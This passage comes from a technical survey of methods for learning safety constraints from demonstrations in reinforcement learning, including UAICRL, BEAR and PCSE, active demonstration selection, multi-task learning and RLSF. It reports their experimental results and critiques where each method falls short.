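The entropy term changes only how the network trains. Unlike the pessimistic cost, the policy's cost contains no penalty for epistemic uncertainty, so anyone who freezes the network and uses its ordinary output gets no warning about C. UAICRL does reduce the policy's risk from random disturbances, by limiting the cost of its worst outcomes instead of the average cost.

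UAICRL generates trajectories with two flow networks, one trained on the demonstrations and one on the nominal trajectories. The flow is like water that enters at the start state and drains out where the recorded trajectories end, and training makes each state's inflow match its outflow. To generate a trajectory, the generator moves through the environment, choosing actions with more flow more often. All trajectories from the network trained on demonstrations count as permitted, and all those from the other network count as forbidden.

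Nobody checks these labels against the rule. The expert flow receives a reward of 1 for ending where a demonstration ended and nothing for the earlier steps. In the cartoon with the lion, both bridges lead to the same goal, so the expert flow can generate a trip over the lower bridge, which is then labelled as permitted. Suppose such trips make up 10 percent of the expert data. In the maximum-entropy model, learning stops when the policy takes the lower bridge on 10 percent of its trips, and it meets the lion on each of them. The feasibility of that bridge settles at 0.04 instead of falling towards zero. Conversely, a permitted trip generated by the nominal flow creates a false-forbidden error unless enough demonstrations outweigh it.

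Chou and colleagues also generate trajectories, but they label a trajectory as unsafe only if it outperforms the expert's. This is justified if the expert is optimal, whereas the flow labels have no comparable justification.

UAICRL still did well in tests. Xu and Liu added random noise to the movements of the benchmark's five robots and trained each method with four random seeds. The table shows the percentage of test runs that broke the true constraint.

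| Task | Anwar and colleagues | Variational | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 67 | 57 | 7 |
| Ant | 52 | 37 | 42 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Pendulum | 93 | 91 | 52 |

UAICRL also earned the most reward before the first violation on all five robots. These numbers combine the benefits of the generated data and the more careful policy. To separate the two, Xu and Liu ran a version without generated data. It did noticeably worse on HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker, but about as well on the swimmer and the pendulum, which have fewer state variables. They explain that a dataset of fixed size covers less of a larger space, so extra trajectories help more there. They show this comparison only as training curves and give no number for the generated data's contribution.

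The tests use the training task, so they don't show what happens in places like C. On a small grid, Xu and Liu show that the method of Anwar and colleagues marked several permitted cells as forbidden, and that UAICRL marked fewer of them after generating a path the expert hadn't demonstrated. In that example, the generated data loosened the constraint, which helps correct a false-forbidden error but would make a false-safe error worse.

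### Exploring with an expert on call

Yue and colleagues let the learner choose where to collect data. Their learner doesn't know how the environment works. Whenever it tries an action, it observes the next state and also what the expert would do in the current one. For an action it has tried $N$ times, the error in the estimated cost is, with high probability, at most

$$\min\left\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}},\; C_{\max}\right\}$$

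where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost, $\ell$ grows slowly with $N$, and $\sigma$ depends on the task.

Their first algorithm, BEAR, replaces the task's reward with this error bound and trains a policy on it. The policy then heads for actions it has rarely tried. BEAR recomputes the bound after each round and stops once the largest value, divided by $1-\gamma$, is below a target $\varepsilon$. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

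$$\frac{\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the target error quadruples this limit. Because $\sigma$ itself contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by about a million. It also roughly quadruples if the smallest nonzero reward advantage in the environment is half as large, since a weak temptation is harder to tell from no temptation at all. These are worst-case limits, and a real task may need far fewer samples.

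BEAR samples parts of the environment that no good policy would visit. The second algorithm, PCSE, avoids some of this by exploring only with policies that could still be optimal, meaning those that earn nearly as much reward as the best estimated policy and stay within an enlarged cost limit. PCSE needed the fewest samples to learn among six exploration strategies tested in four small grids.

The guarantees need finitely many states and actions, a known reward, and either a hard constraint or an expert who always acts the same way in a given state. The most demanding assumption is that the learner can see the expert's choice in every state it visits, which a fixed set of recordings can't provide.

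Even then, the guarantee covers only the smallest constraint that explains the expert. Cell B in the earlier grid isn't part of that constraint, and asking the expert what to do in the cell just left of it doesn't help, because from there the routes through B and around it both take five moves. Yue and colleagues saw this in two of their four grids, where the learned constraint never fully matched the true one because some forbidden cells had no effect on what the expert did. Exploration removes errors that come from too few samples, but an error like the one at B would remain however many samples were collected.

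### Choosing the next demonstration

One demonstration of a different task can show whether B is forbidden. In this task, the expert must go from the cell left of B to the cell right of it. The direct route through B takes two moves, and the detour along the middle row takes four. B is forbidden if the expert takes the detour and permitted if the expert goes straight.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of such tasks. They assume that the expert takes locally shortest paths, so a path bends only where something forces it to. If the known limits on the robot's motion can't explain a bend, the path must be touching the edge of an unknown forbidden region. The bend also shows which side of the path that region is on.

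They fit a Gaussian process to these contact points. This model describes a whole distribution over possible boundaries, and with the usual settings it becomes less certain farther from the data, which a ReLU network doesn't reliably do. The learner then chooses its next request as follows:

1. Draw several plausible boundaries from the Gaussian process.
2. On each boundary, find the point where the model is least certain.
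3. Pick a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should press against the boundary at that point. The learner doesn't know whether the forbidden region bulges outwards there or curves inwards, so it picks one pair for each case.
4. Collect the demonstrations, refit the model and repeat.

The comparison method picks starts and goals at random. In simulation, Qiu and colleagues measured the percentage of sampled positions that each method misclassified. For one obstacle and a simple wheeled robot, the error was 0.4 percent with chosen demonstrations and 5.1 percent with random ones. For a quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the errors were 0.8 and 5.8 percent. The advantage was smallest for a box-shaped obstacle, with errors of 2.4 and 3.1 percent. They also ran the method on a real robot arm with seven joints, but they give no accuracy figure because sampling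 a seven-dimensional space is hard.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method needs substantially less data, but their results compare accuracy after the same number of rounds, which doesn't show how many demonstrations the method saves. The demonstrations in the simulations also came from a solver with a known objective instead of a human expert. A person would follow the shortest path less exactly, so some bends in the path would come from habit instead of an obstacle.

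### Demonstrations from many tasks

If nobody can request specific demonstrations, recordings of many different tasks can serve the same purpose. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* assumes that the tasks have different rewards but share one constraint. The learner trains a separate policy for each task and a single constraint network on the data from all tasks. A place may look forbidden in one task only because the expert had no reason to go there. If the expert crosses it in another task, the learner has evidence that it is permitted.

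The main test was a maze in which the simulated Ant robot can walk through the walls but shouldn't. Ten tasks led from the left side of the maze to different cells on the right. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking their average or highest cost didn't fix this. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. Combining networks after training can't replace combining the data, because each separate network has already learned to treat corridors its expert didn't use as walls.

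Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but the paper's condition for identifying any constraint exactly is much stricter. It requires as many sufficiently different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must reduce each expert's reward. The grid with cells A and B has 15 cells and 4 moves, so it would need 60 expert policies. The paper calls exact identification too strong a goal and offers a weaker guarantee. If the training tasks are sampled randomly from a distribution and the candidate constraints include the true one, then with enough tasks the learned policies are nearly as safe as the experts, on average, over new tasks from that distribution.

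A low average violation rate can hide constraint exploitation. If one task in a hundred makes a forbidden route attractive, and the policy takes that route on every trip in that task, the average is only 0.01 violations per trip. The guarantee also doesn't apply when someone reuses the frozen network for a task they chose, because that task isn't a random draw. Route C appears in the evidence only if at least one training task makes it more attractive than the expert's route.

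### Asking people to judge new trajectories

A person who watches a trajectory can recognize a violation even if no expert has done the task. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) builds on this with a method called reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF). In each round, the agent collects trajectories, an evaluator watches some of them, and the learner updates the cost network and the policy. The evaluator splits each trajectory into segments and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it breaks the rule.

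A long unsafe segment doesn't show which step was at fault. Chirra and colleagues give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the result. If a state and action appear $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones, the ideal classifier outputs

$$\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

and the learned cost is 1 if this is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forbidden step never appears in a safe segment, so its ratio is zero and its cost is 1. A permitted step that appears in four safe segments and six unsafe ones also gets a cost of 1. All the errors are therefore false-forbidden, and a policy that meets the learned constraint also meets the true one. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and has seen every state and action. It says nothing about places without labels, where the cost again depends on how the network extrapolates.

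To use the evaluator's time well, RLSF shows only trajectories that contain enough new states. It turns each state into a short binary code and counts a state as new if no earlier labeled trajectory contained that code. With about 1,950 queries, this worked better than choosing 2,000 trajectories at random or by the network's uncertainty. But the code depends only on the direction of the state vector, not its length. If the state is a two-coordinate position, $(-3, 1)$ and $(-30, 10)$ have the same code, so RLSF might never show the evaluator trajectories that enter a forbidden zone far out in a familiar direction.

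Labels can separate C from E, which no penalty or detector could do. When the policy trains on the new task, it takes C first. The trip is new, and the evaluator marks it as unsafe. The cost of C rises to 1, whereas ordinary retraining would have raised it only to just above the budget of 0.1. The policy then tries E, the evaluator marks it as safe, and the policy earns 12 without any expert for the new task.

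On three simulated robots with a speed limit, the trained policies broke the limit in at most 0.3 percent of steps and earned 76 to 94 percent of the reward of the best run with a known cost. Chirra and colleagues also froze the cost network from a simple point robot and used it to train a four-legged robot to move in a circle. This robot broke the rule in 0.18 percent of steps, compared with 0.63 percent for one trained on the true cost, but earned about a quarter less reward. Both the point robot and the four-legged robot had the same task, so this doesn't test whether the frozen network would work with a new reward.

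In these experiments, a script instead of people labeled the trajectories using the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would contain errors. In the tasks with small obstacles and in the driving scenarios, the script also labeled every step separately, which would take a person far longer than judging whole trajectories. The driving scenarios required step-by-step labels because an untrained policy drove so badly that every longer segment would have been labeled unsafe, and the network can't learn from labels that are all the same.

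### Entering forbidden states to learn about them

RLSF learns that C is forbidden only after the agent has taken C. It also collects labels between rounds. If the agent makes twenty trips per round, all twenty may break the rule before the first label arrives, and even one violation might destroy a physical robot.

The exploration algorithms have the same problem. BEAR puts no limit on cost and steers exploration toward untried actions. PCSE limits estimated cost, but adds an allowance of four times the current error bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, that bound starts at 100, so the allowance starts at 400. If a single step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the limit rules out nothing until the error bound has fallen below about 25. The limit is therefore loosest at the start, when PCSE has the least information about the constraint.

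Demonstrations are safer to collect because the expert knows the rule and stays in control. Qiu and colleagues point out that their method needs no examples of violations. Its requests for demonstrations can still be dangerous, because the learner chooses start and goal positions using its own uncertain model. Most of these positions must have at least a 55 percent probability of being safe under the model, but one needs only 30 percent. An expert would refuse to start inside an obstacle, and the refusal would show that the position is forbidden, but the algorithm has no step that uses this information.

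People can also judge a trajectory before a robot carries it out. A generator like the one in UAICRL could propose trajectories, and a person could label them instead of the flow network. The simulator wouldn't have to contain the danger. The simulator in the cartoon has no lion, but someone who knows about the lion can still mark the lower bridge as forbidden. However, the evaluator has to foresee consequences that the recording doesn't show. If a clip ends when the car from the earlier example is 30 meters from the wall, someone who doesn't know the car's stopping distance will label the clip as safe.
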